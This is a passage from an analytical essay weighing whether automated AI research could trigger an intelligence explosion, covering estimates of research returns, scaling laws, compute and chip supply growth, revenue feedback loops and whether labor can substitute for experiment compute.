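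With compute held fixed, an intelligence explosion therefore requires a third of r to exceed 1, which means r must be above 3. Dividing the estimates of 1.89, 1.26 and 0.96 by 3 gives 0.63, 0.42 and 0.32, all well below the threshold of 1. The top of Eth and Davidson's range is still above it, at 1.3 after the same division.

The two-thirds figure for compute is based on lab budgets. If a lab spends its money sensibly, the share it spends on each input should be proportional to how much a small percentage increase in that input would help. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so compute's share was 59 percent. A fuller calculation, which counts only research staff but includes their equity, gives about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill used a value between the two.

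This is a reasonable way to estimate what one more researcher or chip is worth today, but it is much less informative about a lab with a million AI researchers and the same number of chips. The answer for such a lab depends on how easily labor can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports opposite answers to that question from two plausible models. The figures below 1 are therefore a reason for caution about the larger estimates, and the division by three is no more certain than the numbers it corrects.

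### The experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think little more can be learned from the existing data, and propose experiments instead. In one, a lab would randomly assign different compute budgets to its researchers and compare how many improvements they found. If researchers with a tenth of the usual compute found nearly as many, the division by three would be much too large a reduction. In another, researchers would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, since a lab that can trust small runs needs less compute to test each idea.

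Ho and Whitfill would also like to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. Existing studies mostly compare finished models, which differ in both. A controlled experiment could change one and keep the other fixed. If most of the past gains came from data, they would lower their odds of a software intelligence explosion. But they add that AI could help improve data too, for instance by filtering it or writing more varied problems.

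Testing whether a method works at the scale of the largest models requires training a model at that scale, which only a few companies can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper ways to estimate the returns. A lab could vary the amount of AI labor on a project instead of reassigning human staff, or ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers would be guessing, but their answers would at least be estimates of the relevant quantity.

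Even good experiments would not fix a problem with Jones's model. He built it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply that number many times over within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that a lab with enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time to run.

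### Measuring the whole loop at once

A high r is not sufficient if better AI adds little to research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three numbers, and say that acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

r × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained as efficiency grows

They set r to 1 because staff, experiment compute and efficiency each roughly tripled every year in the data they use, so output grew as fast as input. The last number, 6.5, comes from the historical relation between a model's training compute and its ECI score. They assume that a more efficient method raises the score by as much as an equivalent increase in compute, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

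Nobody has measured well how much each additional ECI point raises research productivity, so the paper calculates how large the increase must be for acceleration to sustain itself. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each point must raise productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

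Suppose better methods double efficiency, which adds 4.5 points to the next model. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, those points double research effort. With r at 1 and no duplicated work, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, so it takes the same amount of time. If each point adds only 9 percent, research effort rises by 48 percent, and the next doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last.

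The 9 percent comes from a rough comparison over about a year and a half. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with its coding agent Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic engineers answering a survey for the launch of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If 16 points brought a fourfold gain, each point brought about 9 percent, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is roughly 4. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to bring a gain of about 11.7-fold, which is e^(16/6.5). (The 15 percent compounds continuously, so the total is higher than 1.15 to the sixteenth power.)

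Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the survey asked about engineers' work, which is only part of research. But the 9 percent figure is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful help to being heavily used, and they say it is probably rising. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

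Some points may have raised productivity by much more than the average. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points made engineers only 1.2 times as productive, and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the later points would then have raised productivity by about 15 percent, and the loop would already be at the threshold. No published data show whether the gain was spread this way.

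The result is just as sensitive to r. If research effort triples every year, as the authors assume, the threshold depends heavily on the rate of efficiency growth.

| Efficiency growth per year | r | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.63 | 24% | 50-fold |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | 11.7-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% | 2-fold |

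If efficiency grows tenfold, which is Ho's best guess, the fourfold gain the engineers reported would be more than enough. The calibration can therefore show that the loop is too weak only if efficiency grows at roughly the slower rate of the older estimate.

There are reasons to doubt the third row, though. The tenfold estimate is recent, and research effort may also have grown faster lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Some of the measured efficiency gains may come from methods that help only in larger training runs. A lab with a fixed stock of chips couldn't count on repeating those gains, however many researchers it had.

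### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

Naam uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues to argue that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger for an intelligence explosion. The published comparison is between 15 percent and 9 percent, which differ by a factor of less than two. Getting a factor of 5 to 10 requires a much lower estimate of how much AI adds to research.

Such an estimate isn't hard to justify. If labor is a third of research effort and compute the rest, making labor four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold. Spread over 16 ECI points, that is 3 percent per point, roughly a fifth of the threshold. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. By the same calculation, a twofold gain comes to about 1.4 percent per point, less than a tenth of the threshold.

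Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second method, which they don't use for their main result but which gives a similar answer. Older data on the trade-off between training a better model and running it for longer imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the AI. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI, which labs haven't published. If the share were a tenth, an extra point would raise research effort by 1.5 to 3 percent, which again falls short by a factor of 5 to 10.

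Naam also relies on evidence about how AI performs in practice. According to Smith's summary, the essay's main points are that AI automates only short pieces of research in OpenAI's data, that diminishing returns make each gain in capability worth less, and that there was no sign that overall progress had accelerated. Naam's follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares the length of tasks AI completes inside companies with the lengths that benchmark scores suggest. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If benchmarks overstate usefulness by that much, an extra ECI point may help real research less than engineers think.

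This is a good argument that the loop was weak in the period the data cover, but it is less convincing about the near future, because the quantities that make the loop weak are changing quickly. In the calculation from research budgets, the loop's strength is proportional to the share spent on running AI. A lab that spent half its research budget this way would reach the threshold at the upper estimate of what a point is worth, and one that spent all of it would roughly reach the threshold at the lower estimate. OpenAI's 100-fold rise began from an unknown and perhaps tiny base, but at that pace a factor of 5 or 10 is a small margin. The share can't keep rising like that for long, because it can't exceed 100 percent.

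Naam's multiple also depends on r being about 1. If r is about 2, as Ho's higher estimate of efficiency growth would imply, the multiple is smaller, but the loop still needs to be about 2.5 to 5 times stronger.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects to extrapolating from gradual gains at all. As Smith reports the argument, AI went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026, and AI research, like mathematics, produces results that a computer can check. AI's skill at research might then rise just as abruptly, and the value of past ECI points would be a poor guide to the value of later ones. The comparison is imperfect because a proof checker can verify a proof quickly and with little compute, while checking a new training method can take a large experiment. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*,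 Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with skeptics that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how productive they are at work.

The claim that progress is not accelerating has also become harder to defend since September, because METR now attributes most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. Naam acknowledged from the start that he might be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change the conclusion.

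## Why does steady progress need exponentially more compute, and can the supply keep up?

The estimates of r describe what AI research could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. In practice, labs have kept adding chips, and the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90 percent range of fourfold to sixfold. Anyone who extends the trend in AI capabilities also assumes, often without saying so, that this growth will continue.

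### How a scaling law works

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. A scaling law is a formula that estimates the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Cunningham and colleagues still treat the Chinchilla formula, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, as the basic one:

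loss = floor + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of text, and a and b are constants. The floor is there because even a perfect model couldn't always predict a writer's next word.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. A lab with ten times the compute gets the best results by making the model about three times larger and training it on about three times as much text. According to the formula, this closes about 30 percent of the gap between the loss and its floor. The next tenfold increase closes about 30 percent of what remains. Each halving of the gap therefore takes about 90 times as much compute.

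A lower loss is useful only if the model also gets better at tasks. Tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and a model usually goes from failing a given task to passing it over a limited range of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute lets it pass another group of tasks. No theory guarantees that each group will raise a capability index by the same amount, but on the ECI the gains are nearly equal. Cunningham and colleagues describe the score as rising almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude.

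The slope of that line is the 6.5 in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points. A tenfold increase equals about 2.3 of these multiplications, so it adds about 15 points.

### A straight line with exponential inputs

Suppose a lab wants to gain 15 points every year by adding compute alone. Compute has historically become about 30 percent cheaper each year, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from spring 2026. If the first training run costs $1 billion, the plan looks like this:

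| Year | ECI score | Training compute | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 | $1 billion |
| 1 | 165 | 10 | $7 billion |
| 2 | 180 | 100 | $49 billion |
| 3 | 195 | 1,000 | $343 billion |

A chart of the scores would show a straight line, but it would not show that the fourth point cost 343 times as much as the first. The scores would rise more slowly as soon as the lab could no longer afford these increases in cost.

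Labs make progress through better methods as well as more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. At 6.5 points per e-fold, fivefold annual growth in compute accounts for 10.5 of those points. The remaining 3.5 points imply that better methods raise efficiency about 1.7-fold a year. If efficiency had grown threefold a year, which is the usual estimate, better methods would have added 7 points a year, for a total of nearly 18.

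These figures aren't fully consistent, possibly because the slope of 6.5 overstates the effect of compute alone. It comes from comparing models released at different times, and later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The slope may therefore include gains that came from the methods.

A lower slope also makes self-sustaining acceleration harder to reach. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, effective compute grows fiftyfold. Gaining 14 ECI points a year then means a slope of 3.6 points per e-fold of effective compute. At that slope, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 13 percent for acceleration to sustain itself, compared with 7 percent at a slope of 6.5. Over 16 points, the required gain is more than eightfold, so the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would no longer be enough, even with tenfold efficiency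 growth.

### Practice and longer thinking

Labs now also use compute to improve performance in two other ways. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on tasks that are scored automatically. At inference, a reasoning model can work for longer before it answers. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published a chart for each method showing that the score on a mathematics competition rose roughly with the logarithm of compute.

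Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares the gains from longer thinking at inference with those from more reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised the score from about 20 to about 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to about 66 percent. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking.

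This is a lot of compute, but the comparison rests on one early model. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues noted that scaling laws for reinforcement learning were still largely unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether newer methods do better. Reinforcement learning also started with little compute. A lab can increase that amount a hundredfold while it is a tiny part of the total, but can't do so again once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining.

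Longer thinking has a different drawback, because the lab pays for it every time someone uses the model. In a feedback loop where AIs do the research, if they have to think ten times longer to solve harder problems, a data center can run only a tenth as many of them at once.

In a later analysis of METR's tests, Ord found moderate evidence that the cost of an AI agent was rising faster than the length of the tasks it could complete. For some models, the cost per hour of human work was close to what a person would charge. Todd gives a much lower figure for easier work, saying that Anthropic's coding tools can do a one-hour task for about $0.30 that would cost $30 if a person did it. These findings are compatible because an agent may need many attempts and a lot of thinking at the limit of its abilities, but do shorter tasks cheaply. If automated research depended on the longest tasks AI could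 manage, it would be expensive at first and get cheaper as later models handled those tasks easily.

### What a small gain can be worth

Logarithmic returns don't necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion. Each step forward takes several times as much compute as the last, but the steps are measured by a test score, and a small rise in a score can make a large practical difference.

If a project has 100 steps and fails when any step goes wrong, an AI that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish the project 13 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will finish 90 percent of the time. A gain of less than two percentage points on a test of single steps therefore turns a system that usually fails into one that a company could rely on.

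Whether returns look poor therefore depends on the scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that a tenfold increase in training compute, with no change in methods, multiplies a model's time horizon by about 2.8. Measured by time horizon, each tenfold increase brings a larger absolute gain than the one before. If the first takes the horizon from 10 hours to 28, the second takes it to about 80. The returns still diminish in proportional terms, because doubling the time horizon requires more than four times the compute.

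The feedback loop depends on how much research an AI can do. If each ECI point raises research productivity by a fixed percentage, productivity rises exponentially with the score, which cancels the logarithmic relation between compute and score. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for an explosion already includes that relation, and can still be met if each point is valuable enough. Logarithmic returns alone therefore can't rule out an explosion, but they do make steady progress expensive, at least until better methods or greater value make up for the compute.

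### How fast the supply is growing

Labs can't keep increasing training compute fivefold a year unless the world makes enough chips. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

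The stock of AI chips is already large, and a single supplier can now add noticeably to it in three months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the chips sold by January 2026 had the capacity of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI.

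| Measure | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute for leading language models | 5-fold |
| Computing power of the largest AI data center | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |
| Length of the longest training runs | 1.4-fold |

Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while if leading labs take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI finds that a lot of AI compute still goes to other users, so the labs have some room to do this. But if training compute grows fivefold a year and total supply grows 2.5-fold, the share used for leading training runs doubles every year. A share of 10 percent would reach 80 percent in three years. After that, the labs' training compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

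Longer training runs can't fill the gap for long either. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but finds that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. A very long run is out of date before it ends, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, runs reach that nine-month limit around 2027, with a 90 percent range of 2025 to 2029. Labs could respond by training on more chips at once, and the record for the largest AI data center has been doubling every seven months, by Epoch AI's count.

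In a discussion of what AI might look like in 2040, a researcher at Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to slow from fivefold a year, starting within about two years. If it fell to 2.5-fold a year, compute would add about 6 ECI points a year instead of 10.5. Even if methods kept improving at the same pace, total progress would drop from 14 points a year to between 9 and 10.

### What could hold supply back

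Money is the most visible limit. Annual investment in AI infrastructure and equipment is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI. Because compute gets 30 percent cheaper each year, buying 2.5 times as much as the year before means spending 75 percent more. At that rate, annual spending would grow from $1 trillion to about $16 trillion in five years, roughly half of current US GDP. If purchases of compute grew fivefold a year, spending would exceed all of US GDP within three years, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues call "running out of GDP".

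Todd reports that the price of compute, which had been falling, rose by 30 percent over four months in early 2026, its first sharp increase. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81-fold in the first quarter, but Todd thought that pace could not continue, partly because there wasn't enough compute to serve the customers.

Time is a less obvious limit. A lab that needs more compute can rent chips almost at once, but larger expansions have to begin years in advance. Epoch AI estimates these delays:

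| Investment by one lab | What it has to do | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a leading chip factory from scratch | 4 to 5 years |

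If new chips take six months to arrive, a lab can train a model, see how customers like it, and then order chips for a model ten times larger. But if they take five years, investors have to pay for the factory long before anyone knows whether the models that use its chips will be worth the money. Investors will sometimes take that risk, but probably not for every tenfold increase.

Power could be a harder limit in the longer run. The January 2026 stock of AI chips needs more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At the same efficiency, a hundred times as much compute would need 1,000 gigawatts, around twice average US electricity use. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the actual requirement would be lower, but efficiency would have to improve about a hundredfold to keep power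 demand near today's level.

Local opposition has had a smaller effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports in *The Economist* that it led developers to cancel at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. The $85 billion is less than a tenth of one year's investment. But the pace of cancellations matters more than the total, and moving a project to another site may delay it by a year or more.

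The supply of compute can probably keep growing quickly for several more years, but fivefold annual growth looks very hard to sustain. This is a strong argument against extending today's capability trends far into the 2030s, but a weaker one against an intelligence explosion before then, because even 2.5-fold annual growth multiplies the world's yearly supply of new compute by almost 100 in five years.

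### What slower compute would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues tried to calculate how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress. In their model, an AI system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and methods improve according to the Jones equation. They replace research labor in that equation with experiment compute, so only more compute speeds up research.

METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's total compute for research and training also grew at a steady rate. In the model, both can be true only if time horizon is a power of effective compute, so that each doubling of effective compute multiplies time horizon by the same factor.

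Time horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, and a doubling that took 7 months takes 14. Slower compute growth delays progress both by slowing the growth of training compute and by slowing the discovery of better methods.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, so comparing models within a family isolates the effect of compute. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within the groups they compared, and 95 percent after they allowed for some models having an inefficient balance of size and training data. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude, but they do not consider it decisive because it flattens somewhat at the top and comes from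 only two families.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. These projections imply that compute grows at nearly its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. The researchers assume that growth after 2030 stays at the 2029–2030 rate.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, half completed | 2 years |
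| One-month tasks, half completed | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80 percent completed | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. Suppose the doubling time lengthens from 7 to 14 months after three years. A milestone five doublings away still arrives on schedule, just before the change, but one ten doublings away takes 104 months instead of 70, a delay of almost three years.

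If the flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delay for one-week tasks would be seven years instead of two. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth still reduces time horizon growth by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent without them.

AI systems that do research would make a much larger difference, but the model leaves them out. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute matters, so no amount of extra labor, human or AI, can speed up research. They state plainly that this assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Their forecast therefore shows what happens to the trend if there is no explosion, and isn't evidence against one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, guessed that compute limits would slow growth somewhat, but that AI research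 would be substantially automated once the horizon reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for one-month tasks.

That point may already have arrived. Todd estimated a time horizon of around 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, which is longer than any task in METR's test. A working month is about 167 hours, or two more doublings, so at the old pace AI would reach one-month tasks in mid-2027. The forecast's dates for this milestone now look too late, because AI may reach it before compute growth slows. The proportional relation could still hold for later milestones.

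### When AI pays for its own compute

The supply of compute also depends on AI progress itself, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, investment buys effective compute, the compute lets AI take over more work, and the extra output pays for further investment.

Cunningham and colleagues add two such loops to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. In one, revenue pays for training compute or data, which improves the next model directly. In the other, it pays for the compute that researchers and AI agents use to find better methods. Growth accelerates if the strengths of these two loops and the software loop add up to more than 1, which can happen even if the software loop would fade on its own.

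They leave the measurement for later work, but their numbers allow a rough estimate. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year while the ECI has risen 14 points a year, so each point comes with about 8 percent more revenue. The estimate assumes that higher scores caused all of that growth, that compute accumulates in proportion to revenue, that r is 1, and that compute makes up two-thirds of research effort.

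| Loop | Strength |
|---|---|
| AI improves software (9 percent per ECI point) | 0.59 |
| Revenue buys training compute | 0.51 |
| Revenue buys research compute | 0.34 |
| Total | 1.44 |

Under these assumptions, the loops together are well above the threshold, though the software loop alone is not. If AI raised research productivity by only 1.4 percent per point, as the lower survey estimates suggest, the total would be about 0.94, just short of 1.

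These numbers are rough, and the assumptions mostly err toward faster growth. Some of the revenue growth came from customers discovering products that already existed. One company can double its chips when its revenue doubles, but if every company tries this at once, the price of chips rises and each company gets fewer for its money. Chip sales have grown at a fairly steady 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the loop doesn't appear to have begun accelerating.

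Revenue also can't triple every year once AI companies earn a large part of the world's income. After that, the loop depends on how much AI increases the output of the whole economy, and so far that effect is small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Putting that figure into the same formula gives the training compute loop a strength of about 0.002.

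This could change quickly if AI became a full substitute for office workers. Todd notes that an H100 rents for about $2 an hour and can run roughly ten workers at the level of GPT-5. If those workers were at human level, the rent could rise towards a typical US white-collar wage of about $50 an hour. Ignoring power and other costs, a $30,000 chip pays for itself in about 20 months at $2 an hour and in less than a month at $50. Finance would then hardly limit the supply, and its growth would depend on how fast companies could build factories and power plants.

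### When AI designs and builds the chips

AI could also help with hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish a feedback loop in chip technology, where AI designs better chips, from one in chip production, where AI and robots make more of them. Both can add to the software feedback loop.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full argument, using a model of research as a network of sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

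Even a 5 percent contribution from AI to chip research could matter, partly because the returns to that research are high. Suppose r is 0.8 for software with the stock of chips fixed, so software progress alone would fade. For chips, r was about 5, based on figures from 1971 to 2014. If AI supplies 5 percent of the input to chip research, each doubling of the AI workforce brings 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and about 0.25 doublings of chip performance. Together they increase the workforce by 1.05 doublings, slightly more than the doubling that produced them, so growth accelerates.

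With the lower estimates of r for software, AI would have to do more of the chip research, supplying about 7 percent of the input at 0.63 and about 14 percent at 0.32. These thresholds are somewhat too high, because better chips also provide more compute for experiments. But the r of 5 for chips comes from four decades of rising transistor counts, and progress may be harder in the next decades, which would raise the thresholds.

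So the slower loops could produce an acceleration that software alone could not, if AI contributes substantially to chip research or earns enough to expand chip production, and if manufacturers can respond. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. But a new chip factory takes four or five years to build, so each trip around the production loop is slow until AI and robots can also speed up construction. An explosion of this kind would probably begin with several years of unusually fast investment, giving far more warning than one that took place entirely in software.

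## Can AI find better methods without more compute for experiments?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers would have a fixed stock of chips for experiments. They would still need to run experiments, because nobody can reliably predict which changes will improve a language model. To test a new mix of training data, for example, they would have to train one model on the new mix and another on the old one, then compare them. If a lab has a thousand ideas like this and enough chips to test fifty, more ideas won't help much, though better judgment about which fifty to test might.

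Small experiments use less compute, but their results can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Other changes can look useless at small scale but help at large scale. Ho thinks that training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but that it matters a great deal for models the size of GPT-5.

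### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that $500 million, since running 65,000 H100 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $370 million, and those figures are within Epoch AI's ranges. The other $4.5 billion or so is only loosely described as spending on experiments, because it covered synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models as well as test runs of various sizes.

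The $5 billion comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. But two Chinese companies show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of training their released models. Final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million compute budget and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million, though both budgets were much smaller than OpenAI's. These are shares of money, and final runs use chips more fully than experiments do, so their share of the computation is probably somewhat higher.

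Labs wouldn't pay for so many experiments if they weren't useful. But the more an abundant AI workforce could replace experiments with thinking, the less a shortage of experiments would slow it down.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that spends its money sensibly will use about σ percent more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They are complements when σ is below 1, and the scarce input holds back progress.

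The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute for experiments and L is research labor, both set to 1 at today's level. Y is the pace of software progress compared with today's, before ideas get harder to find. α (alpha) measures how much a small percentage increase in compute would help today. ρ (rho) determines how well one input replaces the other, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means the two inputs are complements.

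Now keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to nothing and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). That is a ceiling on the pace of progress, however many researchers the lab has and however clever they are. With α at 0.5, the formula gives these speed-ups:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
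| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon fizzle out. They took a σ of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing, which gives a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6.

A ceiling still allows a burst of progress. Suppose efficiency triples every year today, r and λ are both 1, and abundant AI labor raises the pace of research to the 32-fold ceiling overnight. Efficiency would rise about 36-fold in the first year, but only double in the second and grow by half in the third, because improvements keep getting harder to find and research effort can't increase any further.

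The ceilings also depend heavily on α. With α at two-thirds, the weight that Ho and Whitfill gave compute, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

Whitfill and Wu work out when an explosion can happen with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's share of research has to exceed 1, which is why r had to be above 3 in the earlier example. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find over time. They consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

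### Why AI research may not resemble a factory

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson replied to the Epoch AI argument. Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, and Davidson doubts that any of them apply. They often come from settings where the amount of labor per unit of capital varied by a factor of about two. An explosion would change that ratio by a factor of thousands or more, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

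The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. That gain alone would reach the maximum speedup possible at a ρ of −0.4, even if no researcher became better than the best person. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they are about the effect of better researchers, which the estimates don't measure.

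Studies with longer time horizons tend to find that labor and capital replace each other more easily, perhaps because firms need years to adapt how they work to a new balance of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganize a lab in days or weeks. This seems optimistic for AI research, because testing whether a new way of working produces better models would use some of the same scarce compute.

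Davidson's best argument is that the scarce input is the number of experiments, and that each experiment needs less compute as methods improve. A lab that doubles its efficiency can train a model as capable as GPT-3 with half the compute, so it can run twice as many tests on models of that quality. If the AI workforce doubles at the same time, both inputs to research double, so neither limits the other. Then σ no longer matters, and growth accelerates whenever r is above 1.

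A skeptic can answer that tests on models like GPT-3 teach little about the latest ones, and that the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs doesn't grow. Davidson replies that such experiments have become rarer over the past ten years, because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Progress didn't slow, as it should have if it depended strictly on the number of these experiments. This is good evidence against the extreme view that researchers are useless without more large experiments, but weaker evidence against a ρ of −0.4. Labs hired many more researchers over the same decade, and in the formula that would have kept progress going.

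Davidson also finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts any below 30. A vast number of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, learn more from small ones, stop failing ones early and optimize every part of the process. A washing machine factory has few equivalent opportunities. Some routes to better AI, such as improving the software around a finished model, need few large experiments, and only one route has to work. These thresholds are Davidson's judgment about the quantity in dispute, and Davidson admits that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

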